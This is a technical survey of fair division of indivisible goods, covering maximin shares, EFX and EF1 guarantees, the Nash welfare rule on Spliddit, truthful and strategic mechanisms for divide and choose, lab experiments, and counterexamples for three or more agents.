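Her only maximin partition puts the piano with the painting and the car with the boat, and each pair is worth 10 to her. He takes the car and the boat, worth 12 to him, and neither envies the other. But if he swaps his car for her painting, her goods rise from 10 to 11 in value to her, and his rise from 12 to 17 in value to him. She had good reason not to propose that split, because if he had taken the piano and the car, she would have been left with goods worth only 9 to her.

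When values are additive, such trades preserve the fairness of a maximin partition. Neither agent accepts a trade that makes them worse off, so the cutter keeps at least her maximin share and the chooser keeps at least half the total. The allocation therefore stays EFX in the original sense. There are only finitely many allocations, so the two can trade until no improvement is left, and the result is both fair and efficient. But to find these trades, they must tell each other what they like, which divide and choose doesn't require.

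### Maximising the product

A mediator who knows both agents' values can look for an efficient allocation directly. The maximum Nash welfare rule selects an allocation with the largest product $v_1(A_1) \cdot v_2(A_2)$. It is named after John Nash, who studied this product in his theory of bargaining. In the example, it selects the split the siblings reached by trading, which raised the product from 10 × 12 = 120 to 11 × 17 = 187. Multiplying all of one agent's values by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so one agent can count in dollars and the other in points.

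Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the rule is both EF1 and Pareto efficient for any number of agents with additive values. If the product is positive, efficiency follows because making one agent better off without hurting anyone would increase the product.

For EF1, suppose agent 1 would still envy agent 2 whichever single good we removed from $A_2$. Among the goods in $A_2$ that agent 1 values, let $g$ be the one with the lowest ratio $v_2(g)/v_1(g)$, so that moving it costs agent 2 the least for each unit agent 1 gains. This ratio is no higher than the ratio for the whole bundle, and agent 1 still envies agent 2 without $g$:

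$$\frac{v_2(g)}{v_1(g)} \le \frac{v_2(A_2)}{v_1(A_2)}, \qquad v_1(A_1) + v_1(g) < v_1(A_2).$$

Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$v_2(g)\,\bigl(v_1(A_1) + v_1(g)\bigr) < v_1(g)\,v_2(A_2).$$

The right side minus the left side is how much the product grows when $g$ moves to agent 1. So the original product was not the largest possible, which is a contradiction.

If the only good is a house, every allocation has a product of zero. In such cases the rule first gives something of value to as many agents as possible, and then maximises the product for those agents.

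### The rule on Spliddit

The not-for-profit site Spliddit opened in November 2014 and adopted the product rule for dividing goods on 24 May 2016. Each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods, and the site values a bundle at the sum of its points. Its previous method selected the strongest guarantee it could meet, from envy-freeness through proportionality to the maximin share, and then maximised the total value. In January 2016, a user dividing inherited furniture with three brothers asked why the demo had given one person three of five equally valuable goods and two others one each. The product rule gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

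Caragiannis and colleagues tested the rule on 1,281 cases from the site, with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. In more than 95 percent of them, everyone received their full maximin share, and nobody in any case received less than three quarters of it. The average group had close to three people, so these results are better evidence about groups of three than about pairs. According to *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025), the site had collected about 3,000 cases by 2022, 1,847 of them with three people and six goods.

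For two agents, the rule guarantees only about 62 percent of the maximin share. The table adapts an example from Caragiannis and colleagues to whole numbers.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 161 | 61 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 62 | 38 |

The product is largest, at 100 × 100 = 10,000, when agent 1 gets $x$ and agent 2 gets the other two goods. But agent 1 could divide the goods into two bundles worth 161 each to her, one with $y$ and the other with $x$ and $z$. Agent 2 would then take $y$, and the product would be 161 × 62 = 9,982. The rule therefore gives her 61 points less than she would get from this cut, for a very slightly larger product.

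Maximising the product is NP-hard, but Caragiannis and colleagues found a way to do it fast enough for the site. They maximise the sum of the logarithms of the agents' values, which leads to the same allocation. They replace the logarithm with straight segments that meet the curve at every whole number, because standard optimisation software handles straight lines better than curves. This introduces no error, because all values are whole numbers of points. Their program solved every case from the site in under 3 seconds, and random cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds on average. A case as large as the one with ten siblings and roughly 1,400 goods took about 15 seconds.

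Two agents with 1,000 points each don't need special software. A dynamic programme can go through the goods one at a time and record, for each possible score of the first agent, the highest score the second can get. With 50 goods this takes about 50,000 steps, and the final list includes the scores of every efficient allocation.

*Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) gives Spliddit's years of operation as 2014 to 2022. Ariel Procaccia, one of its creators, later announced on his home page that Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian had got the site working again. The announcement, which was still there in August 2026, mentions a much better algorithm for dividing chores but no change to the rule for goods. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) uses data from the site up to 13 June 2025.

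### Leximin for two additive agents

Plaut and Roughgarden use three goods to show that the product rule can miss a fairer split that is also efficient.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

One agent must get $a$, so suppose it is agent 1. The product rule also gives her $b$, for a product of 8 × 3 = 24. Agent 2 has only $c$ and would still envy her if $b$ were removed, so the allocation is not EFX. He also gets less than his maximin share of 4.

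Leximin, which makes the lowest value as high as possible and then the next lowest, gives agent 1 only $a$ and agent 2 both other goods, for values of 5 and 4. This allocation is EFX and efficient, and both agents get their maximin shares. The product falls to 20 and the total value from 11 to 9, because $b$ goes to the agent who values it less. Plaut and Roughgarden consider this allocation the more intuitively fair one.

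They proved that leximin is both EFX and efficient for two agents with additive values, provided that both value every good and we first rescale their values to the same total. Their proof changes an allocation that is not EFX into one with a higher minimum value. A shorter proof uses the maximin share. Rescale both totals to 1, and suppose agent 1 makes a maximin partition and agent 2 chooses. Agent 1 gets at least her share $\mu_1$ and agent 2 gets at least ½, so the minimum value is at least $\mu_1$. If agent 2 cuts instead, the minimum value is at least $\mu_2$. Leximin maximizes the minimum value, so it gives both agents at least the larger of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Each agent therefore gets at least their maximin share, which implies EFX because both value every good.

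### Worthless goods and complements

The theorem fails if some goods are worthless to one of the agents. In Plaut and Roughgarden's counterexample, both agents value a car at 2. The first also values a painting at 1 and a lamp at 0, while the second values the lamp at 1 and the painting at 0. Efficiency requires giving the painting to the first agent and the lamp to the second. Whoever gets the car then has two goods, and the other agent, who values the second of these at 0, is still envious after it is removed. The stricter version of EFX therefore requires giving both the painting and the lamp to the agent without the car, which is inefficient because only the other agent values one of them.

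Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, point out that this conflict disappears if the zeros become any positive number, however small. The original 2016 version of EFX also avoids it, because that version ignores goods an agent values at zero. Plaut and Roughgarden suggest that if an agent doesn't care about a good, the other agent could have it before the division begins.

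With more agents, positive values do not guarantee that an allocation can be both EFX and efficient. Mahabadi and colleagues found an example with four agents and eight goods, all with positive additive values, in which none of the 65,536 allocations has both properties.

When two agents' values are not additive, EFX and efficiency can conflict even if every good always adds value. Plaut and Roughgarden's example has five goods, and each agent cares most about three sets of them.

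| | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $a$ | $b, d$ | $a, c, d$ |
| Agent 2 | $b$ | $a, d$ | $b, d, e$ |

A bundle is worth as much as the most valuable of these sets it contains, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, for each additional good. A bundle that contains none of these sets is worth 0.1 per good.

Both agents need $d$ to get a set worth 2 or 3. If agent 1 gets $a$, $c$ and $d$, agent 2 values his own bundle at less than 2 but hers at 2 or more, even without $c$. If she gets $b$ and $d$ but not all of her best set, he has none of his three sets and would envy her even if she had only $b$. The same holds with the roles reversed, so in an EFX allocation neither agent can have a set worth 2 or 3.

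Only two allocations are EFX. One gives $a$, $c$ and $e$ to agent 1 and $b$ and $d$ to agent 2, and the other is its mirror image. If agent 1 trades $e$ for agent 2's $d$ in the first allocation, agent 1's value rises from 1.2 to 3 and agent 2's stays at 1.1, so the allocation is not efficient. The mirror image is inefficient for the same reason.

### Diminishing returns are not enough

The goods in that example complement each other, which submodular valuations rule out. Caragiannis and colleagues found that the product rule can fail even EF1 when valuations are submodular, but they could not determine whether an efficient EF1 allocation always exists in that case. In July 2026, two papers independently showed that it does not, even for two agents.

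*Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) gives an example with six goods. Each agent has seven needs and values a bundle by how many of them it meets. The valuations are submodular because a good adds nothing for a need that another good in the bundle already meets. The agents' valuations are identical except that the goods $e$ and $f$ are swapped.

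| Good | Needs it meets for agent 1 | Needs it meets for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| $b$ | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| $c$ | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| $d$ | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| $e$ | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| $f$ | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Suppose agent 1 gets $a$, $c$ and $e$, and agent 2 gets $b$, $d$ and $f$. Agent 1's bundle meets six of her needs, agent 2's meets five of his, and neither envies the other. If she trades $e$ for his $b$ and $f$, her bundle meets all seven of her needs and his still meets five of his. But he now values her four goods at 7, and at 6 if any one of them is removed, so the more efficient allocation is not even EF1.

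Every efficient allocation has this problem. Only $a$ meets need 1 and only $b$ meets need 2, so if one agent has both, the other's value is at most 5. If each has one of them, neither can get more than 6, and they can't both get 6. For both to get 6, each must have $e$ or $f$ to meet need 4. If agent 1 takes $e$, she must also take $c$, and then nothing left for agent 2 meets his need 3. If she takes $f$, she must also take $d$, and he again has an unmet need. The only efficient allocations are therefore the two that give one agent 7 and the other 5. In both, the agent with 5 values the other bundle at 6 after any one good is removed from it.

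The conflict disappears if one of the two agents has additive values. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar choose a bundle $S$ that the submodular agent values as highly as possible, among the bundles worth at most half the total to the additive agent. The additive agent gets the rest, $A$, and so has no envy. Let $g$ be the good in $A$ that the additive agent values most. There are two cases:

- If the additive agent values $S \cup \{g\}$ at least as much as $A \setminus \{g\}$, the submodular agent could have received $A \setminus \{g\}$ instead. She must therefore value $S$ at least as much, so the allocation is EF1.
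- Otherwise, any single good could move from $A$ to $S$ and still leave the additive agent with at least half. Since $S$ was already the best choice, no such good adds anything to it. By diminishing returns, all of $A$ together adds nothing to $S$ either, so the submodular agent has no envy.

If several bundles tie for $S$, choosing the one the additive agent values least makes the allocation efficient.

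When both valuations are submodular, an efficient allocation can still come close to EF1. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar proved that there is always an efficient allocation in which each agent values their own bundle at least two thirds as much as the other bundle without one well-chosen good. They also showed that no fraction above three quarters can be guaranteed.

### Seven goods or eight

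Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, found a different counterexample, with three interchangeable goods of type A and five of type B. An allocation is EF1 only if each agent gets four goods, but for every such allocation, some uneven split is better for both agents.

In both counterexamples, some goods add nothing to certain bundles. Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, changed Mackenzie and Suzuki's example so that every good always adds value, by multiplying each bundle's value by 12 and adding 1 for each good in it. The valuations stay submodular. The table lists all the EF1 splits by what agent 1 receives, with a better split for each.

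| EF1 split | Values of agents 1 and 2 | Better split | Values of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B | 46, 50 | 1 A, 2 B | 47, 53 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 50, 46 | 5 B | 53, 47 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 50, 46 | 5 B | 53, 47 |
| 3 A, 1 B | 42, 50 | 1 A, 2 B | 47, 53 |

In the first row, agent 1 gives up two B goods for one A good, and both agents gain. She now has three goods worth 47 to her, but she values agent 2's five goods at 50 even after any one of them is removed, so the new split is not EF1.

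Teh also proved that eight is the smallest number of goods for which this can happen when every good always adds value, even if the valuations are not submodular. For each agent $i$, let $S_i$ be the bundle she values most among those that would leave her with more envy than EF1 allows, and let $T_i$ be the remaining goods. Any bundle she values more than $S_i$ is safe, meaning that it satisfies EF1 for her. Safe bundles include $S_i$ plus any good from $T_i$, and $T_i$ minus any one good. If both agents can have safe bundles at once, the allocation is EF1, and Pareto improvements keep it EF1 because they never lower either agent's value.

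The agents can fail to find such an allocation only if every safe bundle of this kind for one agent overlaps every such bundle for the other. Teh showed that this requires at least one good in $S_1 \cap S_2$, two in $S_1 \cap T_2$, two in $T_1 \cap S_2$ and three in $T_1 \cap T_2$. These four sets don't overlap, so there must be at least eight goods.

The next table gives the largest number of goods for which two agents always have an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient. The limits of three, four and five goods come from Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar.

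| Valuations of the two agents | Always possible up to |
|---|---|
| Both additive | Any number of goods |
| One additive, one submodular | Any number of goods |
| Every good always adds value | 7 goods |
| Both submodular | 5 goods |
| One additive, one subadditive | 4 goods |
| Both subadditive | 3 goods |

Beyond these limits, agents who insist on EF1 may have to give up some value. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's submodular example, both could gain at least 4 percent by abandoning EF1. For two agents with subadditive valuations, an earlier theorem by Barman and Suzuki guarantees an EF1 allocation whose product of values is at least half the largest possible. No other allocation can then multiply both agents' values by more than $\sqrt{2}$, since that would more than double the product. Mackenzie and Suzuki proved that this bound is the best possible, so insisting on EF1 can deprive both agents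 of a gain arbitrarily close to 41 percent.

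## Playing divide and choose strategically: results on incentives, 2017 to 2025

A cutter who makes a maximin partition gets at least her maximin share whichever bundle the chooser takes. But siblings and spouses usually know something about each other's tastes, and a cutter who can predict the choice may do much better with an uneven cut.

### Cutting with inside knowledge

Suppose the cutter values a piano at 6, a desk at 4 and a clock at 2, while the chooser values them at 2, 3 and 7. There are four possible cuts.

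| Cut | Cutter's worst case | Chooser takes | Cutter ends up with | Chooser ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano against desk and clock | 6 | desk and clock | 6 | 10 |
| Desk against piano and clock | 4 | piano and clock | 4 | 9 |
| Clock against piano and desk | 2 | clock | 10 | 7 |
| Nothing against everything | 0 | everything | 0 | 12 |

If she knows nothing about his tastes, the first cut is the safest because it guarantees her 6. If she knows his values, she should put the clock on its own. He takes it, since it is worth 7 to him and the other two goods together only 5, and she keeps 10 out of 12. Her knowledge lowers his share by 3 points, but he can always get at least half of his total, because one side of any cut is worth at least that much to him.

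The informed cut is risky, though. If she has misjudged him and he prefers the piano and the desk, she is left with a clock worth 2. He could also take them out of spite, giving up 2 points to make her lose 8. Babaioff and Feige note that an even cut is optimal only for a cutter who assumes the worst about the other agent's valuation.

Whether she knows her brother's values also affects which role she should want. If she doesn't know them, she would rather choose, because a cautious brother with these values would put the clock in one bundle and the other two goods in the other, and she would take the piano and the desk. Once she knows his values, she can get the same two goods by cutting.

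### Why honest reports cannot be guaranteed

A mediator could try to remove the temptation by asking both agents for their values and computing the division. Economists call such a rule a mechanism, and it is truthful if no agent can ever get a better bundle by misreporting, whatever the other agent reports. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, described every truthful mechanism that allocates all the goods between two agents with additive values, without using money or chance. Each one combines letting agents pick from menus fixed in advance with letting them swap certain goods if both gain. Divide and choose is not truthful because the chooser's menu depends on what the cutter reports.

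The proof relies on each good having one agent who controls it, meaning that the agent gets it whenever they value it more than everything else together. Suppose both agents value the piano this highly, and the mechanism gives it to agent 1. Agent 2 would change his report if that got him the piano, so agent 1 must keep it whatever he reports. If his new report stays fixed and she changes hers to any other that values the piano above the rest combined, she must still get it, because otherwise she would go back to her first report. She therefore controls the piano, and the same argument applies to every other good.

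A mechanism can satisfy EF1 when an agent controls a single good, but not when she controls a pair. Suppose agent 1 controls both the piano and the car, and both agents value each of these at 100 and three other goods at 1 each. Agent 1 gets the piano and the car. Agent 2 gets goods worth at most 3 to him, so he would still envy her if either the piano or the car were removed from her bundle.

With three or more goods, only one kind of truthful mechanism avoids control of pairs. It divides the goods into two sets, one of which may be empty, and assigns one set to each agent before the agents report their preferences. Each agent gets their favourite good from their own set, and the other agent gets the rest of that set. With four goods and two in each set, the resulting allocation is always EF1.

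With five goods, the mechanism no longer guarantees EF1. If one set contains four or five goods, its owner gets one good and the other agent gets four, which is not EF1 when all the goods are equally valuable. The only other split is three and two. Suppose agent 1 values the three goods in her set at 10 each and the two in the other set at 5 and 1, and agent 2 prefers the good she values at 5. She gets goods she values at 10 and 1, and he gets goods she values at 10, 10 and 5, so she envies him even after a good she values at 10 is removed from his share.

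No truthful mechanism of this kind can therefore always give EF1 once there are more than four goods, and since every EFX allocation is EF1, none can always give EFX. The best guarantee in terms of the maximin share is also poor, at a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$$

of the share for $m \ge 2$ goods. With 20 goods that is a tenth. A very simple mechanism achieves it: agent 1 takes her favourite good and agent 2 gets everything else. In any cut, one side has at most $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ goods, none worth more to her than her favourite, so her share is at most $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ times what she gets. Agent 2 always gets his full share, because one side of any cut lacks the good that she took. The mechanism needs only her ranking of the goods, and Amanatidis and colleagues point out that, apart from odd ways of breaking ties, the same is true of every truthful mechanism with a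 nontrivial guarantee of this sort.

Allowing the mediator to throw goods away does not help much. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024) considers truthful mechanisms that ignore the names of the goods and in which neither agent can change the other's bundle without changing their own. For two agents with additive values and no ties, any such mechanism that always gives EF1 can hand out at most three goods.

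Discarding goods does help when each agent wants some goods equally and the others not at all. For a class of valuations that includes these, *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) presents a truthful mechanism that gives EFX and the highest possible total value, leaving goods that nobody wants unallocated. The paper also proves that no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates every good can achieve both, even for two agents with additive values.

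### Fair outcomes from false reports

Even if both agents misreport their values to get the best bundles they can, the resulting allocation may still be fair. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither agent chooses a report at random, and neither can get a better bundle by changing only their own report. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021), in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents*, looked for mechanisms that always have such equilibria and produce allocations in all of them that are fair by the agents' true values.

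For two agents with additive values, they found one in Plaut and Roughgarden's work. The mechanism makes a greedy cut from agent 1's reported values, then gives agent 2 whichever bundle is worth more according to his report. It is not truthful. If both agents value five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, as in the earlier example of a greedy cut, honest reports leave agent 1 with 5 instead of her maximin share of 6. She can do better by reporting 5 and 1 for the two larger goods and 2 for each of the others. The mechanism then puts the good reported at 5 in the first bundle, the three reported at 2 in the second, and the good reported at 1 in the first. This separates the two larger goods from the three smaller ones, so each bundle is truly worth 6 to her.

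Agent 1 can force any cut by choosing the values she reports. To put a single good on one side, she reports 1 for it and $1/(m-1)$ for each of the others. If both sides should have at least two goods, she reports 1 for one good on the first side. She then splits a total of $1+\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon > 0$, equally among the goods on the second side, and a total of $\varepsilon$ equally among the rest of the first side. The greedy method places the good valued at 1 first, adds goods to the second side until its total exceeds 1, and puts the remaining goods on the first side.

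This makes it easy to find an equilibrium. Agent 2 reports honestly, which always gets him the better of the two bundles. Agent 1 works out what he would leave her under each cut and forces the cut that is best for her. Neither can gain by changing their report. In the example with the piano, she reports 1 for the piano, 1 for the desk and 2 for the clock, pretending that the clock is her favourite, and ends up with 10.

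Amanatidis and colleagues also proved that every equilibrium gives both agents their maximin shares. If agent 1 were getting less than hers, she could force a maximin partition and get at least her share from either side. If agent 2 were getting less than his, he could report honestly and get at least half of his total value, which is no less than his share. With additive values, receiving the maximin share implies EFX in its original sense, so every equilibrium allocation is also EFX.

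The theorem guarantees each agent a minimum but does not determine who benefits from strategic play. The chooser can also misreport. Suppose he claims to value the piano, desk and clock at 5, 4 and 3. If the cutter puts the clock on its own, the mechanism gives him the piano and the desk and leaves her the clock, worth 2 to her. Her best response is the even cut, which gives her the piano, worth 6 to her, and gives him the desk and the clock, worth 10 to him. This is also an equilibrium, since he gets the bundle he truly prefers. Both agents get their maximin shares in either equilibrium, but she prefers the first and he prefers the second.

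More generally, in any mechanism where honest reports secure some fraction of the maximin share, every equilibrium secures at least that fraction, because an agent getting less would switch to reporting honestly. For the greedy cut, this argument alone guarantees only five sixths of the share. Strategic play raises the guarantee to the full share because agent 1 uses her reports to correct the mechanism's poor cut.

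The mechanism only sorts and adds, but Amanatidis and colleagues note that finding a best response is NP-hard, by a reduction from PARTITION. If the two agents have the same values and agent 2 reports honestly, agent 1's best cut is a maximin partition. To find it, she must do the same computation that a mediator would need to do to guarantee full shares. If her values have only a few digits, she can do this by dynamic programming. If they have too many digits for that, she may not reach an equilibrium, but an honest report still guarantees her five sixths of her share, and agent 2 can secure all of his without any difficult calculation.

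Other mechanisms show a similar effect. When agents are not strategic, an EFX allocation of four goods may give an agent only two thirds of her maximin share. But if a mechanism for two agents and four goods always has pure equilibria, and all of them are EFX, then every pure equilibrium also gives both agents their full maximin shares. When two agents take turns picking goods, every pure equilibrium is EF1, which is a weaker guarantee than EFX. The first picker can always secure half the total value by picking honestly, and the second can secure half the value that remains after the first pick.

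### Promises that do not reward lying

An agent often has to report her values without knowing how the mediator will use them or what the other agent wants. Babaioff and Feige treat a fair share as a contract for this situation. The mediator calculates the agent's share from her reported valuation and may then give her any bundle worth at least that much according to her report. A cautious agent judges the contract by the worst bundle he could give her, measured by her true values. The share is self-maximising if an honest report makes this worst case as good as possible.

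The full maximin share has this property. Whatever she reports, the mediator can cut the goods into two bundles that are both acceptable under the report. By her true values, at least one of these bundles is worth no more than her maximin share, because no cut produces two bundles that are both worth more. A false report therefore cannot guarantee her more than her maximin share, which is exactly what an honest report guarantees.

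Because computing the exact maximin share is hard, the mediator may want to use an ordinary approximation scheme and promise slightly less, say 90 percent of the share. Consider an agent who values three goods at 10, 9 and 1. Her maximin share is 10, so the mediator promises her 9 and may give her only the second good. If she instead reports 10, 8 and 2, her calculated share is still 10 and the promise is still 9, but the second good alone now appears to be worth 8 and no longer meets the promise. Every bundle that does meet it is truly worth at least 10 to her, so misreporting guarantees her the full share.

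Babaioff and Feige show that this problem affects the maximin share multiplied by any fixed fraction below 1. Their alternative, the ordinal maximin share, uses the agent's ranking of the goods. The mediator applies a fixed list of cuts to that ranking, such as the most valuable good against the second and third. Her share is the highest value, across these cuts, of the bundle worth less to her.

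Suppose she misreports her values but not her ranking. The cut that determines her reported share is still on the list, and both its sides are acceptable. By her true values, one of those sides is worth no more than the share she would get by reporting honestly, so she gains nothing. Babaioff and Feige prove that lying about the ranking doesn't help either. For two agents with additive values and any $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct a share of this type that is always at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the maximin share. A polynomial-time algorithm computes it and finds an allocation that gives each agent at least her share.

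This does not contradict the 2017 impossibility theorem, because a self-maximising share concerns what an agent is guaranteed, not the bundle she eventually gets. An agent who knows the other's values and the mediator's algorithm may still gain from a false report, but an agent who knows neither has no reason to lie to improve her worst case.

### A coin toss for the roles

Tossing a fair coin to decide who cuts reduces the importance of one role's advantage over the other. This lottery, from *Understanding EFX Allocations*, is envy-free on average and always ends in an EFX allocation if each cutter makes the gap between the bundles as small as possible by her own values. An agent with total value $V$ and smallest possible gap $d$ gets at least $(V-d)/2$ as cutter and at least $(V+d)/2$ as chooser, so she averages at least $V/2$.

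Her average doesn't depend on how the other agent cuts, so he cannot lower it by using what he knows about her. She can also use her own knowledge to make a different cut, as long as it leaves her at least as much as the cautious one. But a careless cut can make her envy him even before the toss. With goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, a greedy cut gives her 5. If the other agent's cut would offer her 6 on each side, her average is 5.5 out of 12, which is less than half. To be sure of avoiding this, she needs an exact maximin partition, which is NP-hard to find.

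### Experiments with people

In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) tested how well people exploit the cutter's role, though with a divisible cake. Their subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Essex, cut a line worth 120 points to them, and a computer player took the piece it valued more. Each subject cut the same cake seven times against the same player and saw its values only in the last two rounds. The experimenters paid subjects according to their points.

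Subjects averaged 68 points in the first round, 82 in the fifth and 89 in the seventh, compared with the 60 an even cut would have earned. Most of the improvement came before they saw the computer player's values, so they had learned from its choices. They envied the computer player in only 7 percent of cases, and less often once they knew its values, since a cutter who exploits the chooser keeps more than half.

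Many subjects also made obvious mistakes. If the computer takes the right-hand piece after one cut, moving the next cut further left can only shrink the subject's own piece. Only 24 percent never made this kind of error. The average gains probably overstate what cutters would earn elsewhere, because Kyropoulou and colleagues chose values that made strategic cutting profitable and used a computer as the chooser, which ruled out spiteful choices.

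Experiments with indivisible goods have mostly compared divide and choose with other procedures. In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer (2004) recruited 119 people at the University of Konstanz to divide a pen, a lighter, a mug and some money. In divide and choose, the divider learned how much the other person valued the goods. This made it tempting to bundle a favourite object with all the money, but doing so was risky because the divider did not know how the other person weighed the goods against money.

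Schneider and Krämer compared divide and choose with two procedures in which each good goes to the person who assigns it more points, and the two then compensate each other with money. Participants largely preferred one of these, adjusted Knaster, which also offered the highest average payoff. This advantage disappeared when participants could depart from the rules, for example by changing their stated values after learning the other person's or by withholding compensation. Divide and choose then did about as well as the more sophisticated procedures.

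For *The Simpler, the Better* (2011), Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin asked 39 pairs of students in Montreal to divide six 10-dollar gift certificates that both students wanted. About half the pairs were friends and the rest strangers. Each student first rated all 64 possible allocations for fairness and satisfaction. The pairs then used seven procedures, including divide and choose, in random order and rated the results again.

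Divide and choose did best, along with taking turns, ahead of four procedures designed to guarantee envy-freeness and efficiency. Friends and strangers gave similar ratings. Equality in the number of certificates was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, while envy-freeness, calculated from the students' own points, had no significant effect. A maximin partition or an EFX cut can easily put one valuable good against many less valuable ones, so people who judge fairness by counting goods may reject a cut that satisfies both criteria.

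## Why two agents are special: what fails with three or more, 2014 to 2026

Divide and choose works for two agents because only the chooser picks, and the cutter accepts whatever is left. With three agents, the cutter can divide the goods into three bundles, any of which would satisfy her, and the other two can each pick their favorite. If they pick different bundles, she takes the third and everyone is satisfied. The method fails if both pick the same bundle and would accept no other.

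Someone dividing a cake could trim the popular slice and divide the trimmings separately, but with indivisible goods the smallest change is to move a whole good. Moving one may make a second bundle acceptable to one agent, but may also make it so valuable that the cutter envies whoever gets it.

### Nine goods that three agents cannot share

With three agents, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their maximin share, even when values are additive. An agent's share is now the value of the worst bundle in her best three-way cut. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang published the first counterexamples in 2014, with twelve goods for three agents. Uriel Feige, Ariel Sapir and Laliv Tauber found a smaller one in 2021, with nine goods.

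| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

Each agent's values add up to 120, and each can cut the goods into three bundles they value at exactly 40, so all three maximin shares are 40. The next table shows how the agents value the bundles in one another's cuts.

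| Cut | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's: $abc$, $def$, $ghi$ | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Agent 2's: $adg$, $beh$, $cfi$ | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Agent 3's: $bd$, $ceg$, $afhi$ | 42, 39, 39 | 42, 39, 39 | 40, 40, 40 |

Whoever cuts, the other two both need the same bundle, because each of the others is worth only 39 to them.

No other cut works either. If each good is given the highest value that any of the three agents assigns it, the total is 122. So if everyone gets at least 40, every bundle must be worth between 40 and 42 on this scale. Only five bundles containing $d$ fall in that range. For two of them, the remaining goods cannot be split into two bundles worth at least 40 each, and the other three lead to the cuts in the table.

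The loss is small, since any of these cuts can give everyone at least 39, or 97.5 percent of their share. Feige, Sapir and Tauber proved that no example with nine goods is worse, and that three agents can always get their full shares when there are eight goods or fewer. In 2022, Feige and Alexey Norkin showed that three agents can always get at least 11/12 of their shares, however many goods there are.

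### Deciding whether everyone can get their share

More than a decade ago, Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître asked how hard it is to tell whether some allocation gives everyone their maximin share. In September 2026, Gupta and Seetharaman answered this for additive values in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete*. They showed that the problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete even for five agents. This means it is among the hardest problems in $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP.

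The problem belongs to the class because an algorithm can solve it by answering a series of questions in NP. For each agent, the algorithm checks whether some cut makes every bundle worth at least $t$ to her, and narrows down $t$ until it finds her share. It then checks whether some allocation gives every agent at least her share.

A simpler version of the hardness proof uses PARTITION, with a list of numbers that sum to $2T$. Gupta and Seetharaman start from Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang's five-agent example, which has 19 goods arranged in a five-by-five grid. Every row and column has the same total value, and any cut that gives all five bundles at least this value must follow the rows or the columns. They then adjust the values and add one good for each number in the list.

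Two of the agents do not value the added goods, and of the columns, each would accept only the last. They can't both have it, so the agents must divide the grid by rows. For the other three agents, the last row is worth more than their share, but every other row is worth $T$ less than their share. Only one of them can have the last row, so at least two need added goods worth $T$ each. The added goods are worth $2T$ in total, so everyone can get their share exactly when the list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

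With three agents, no polynomial-time method can solve the problem unless P equals NP, even if the agents agree on the values of all but nine goods. With an unlimited number of agents, the problem stays hard even when all the values are small, so dynamic programming over the possible sums does not solve it in general. For two agents with additive values, the required allocation always exists, although finding it can still be hard.

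### Eight goods with no EFX allocation

The question of whether EFX allocations always exist in general stayed open longer. Procaccia (2020) called it "fair division's biggest problem", as the successor to envy-free cake-cutting. That same year, Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that three agents with additive valuations always have an EFX allocation. In 2022, Akrami, Alon and co-authors showed that this still holds when only one of the three agents has an additive or, more broadly, MMS-feasible valuation and the other two have any monotone valuations.

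Three agents with arbitrary monotone valuations may have no EFX allocation. Akrami, Mayorov, Mehlhorn, Srinivas and Weidenbach discovered this in April 2026 with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. They wrote a formula that can be satisfied exactly when some set of monotone valuations has no EFX allocation. The solver proved that three such agents always have an EFX allocation when there are seven goods, and an analysis of that proof led to a counterexample with eight goods.

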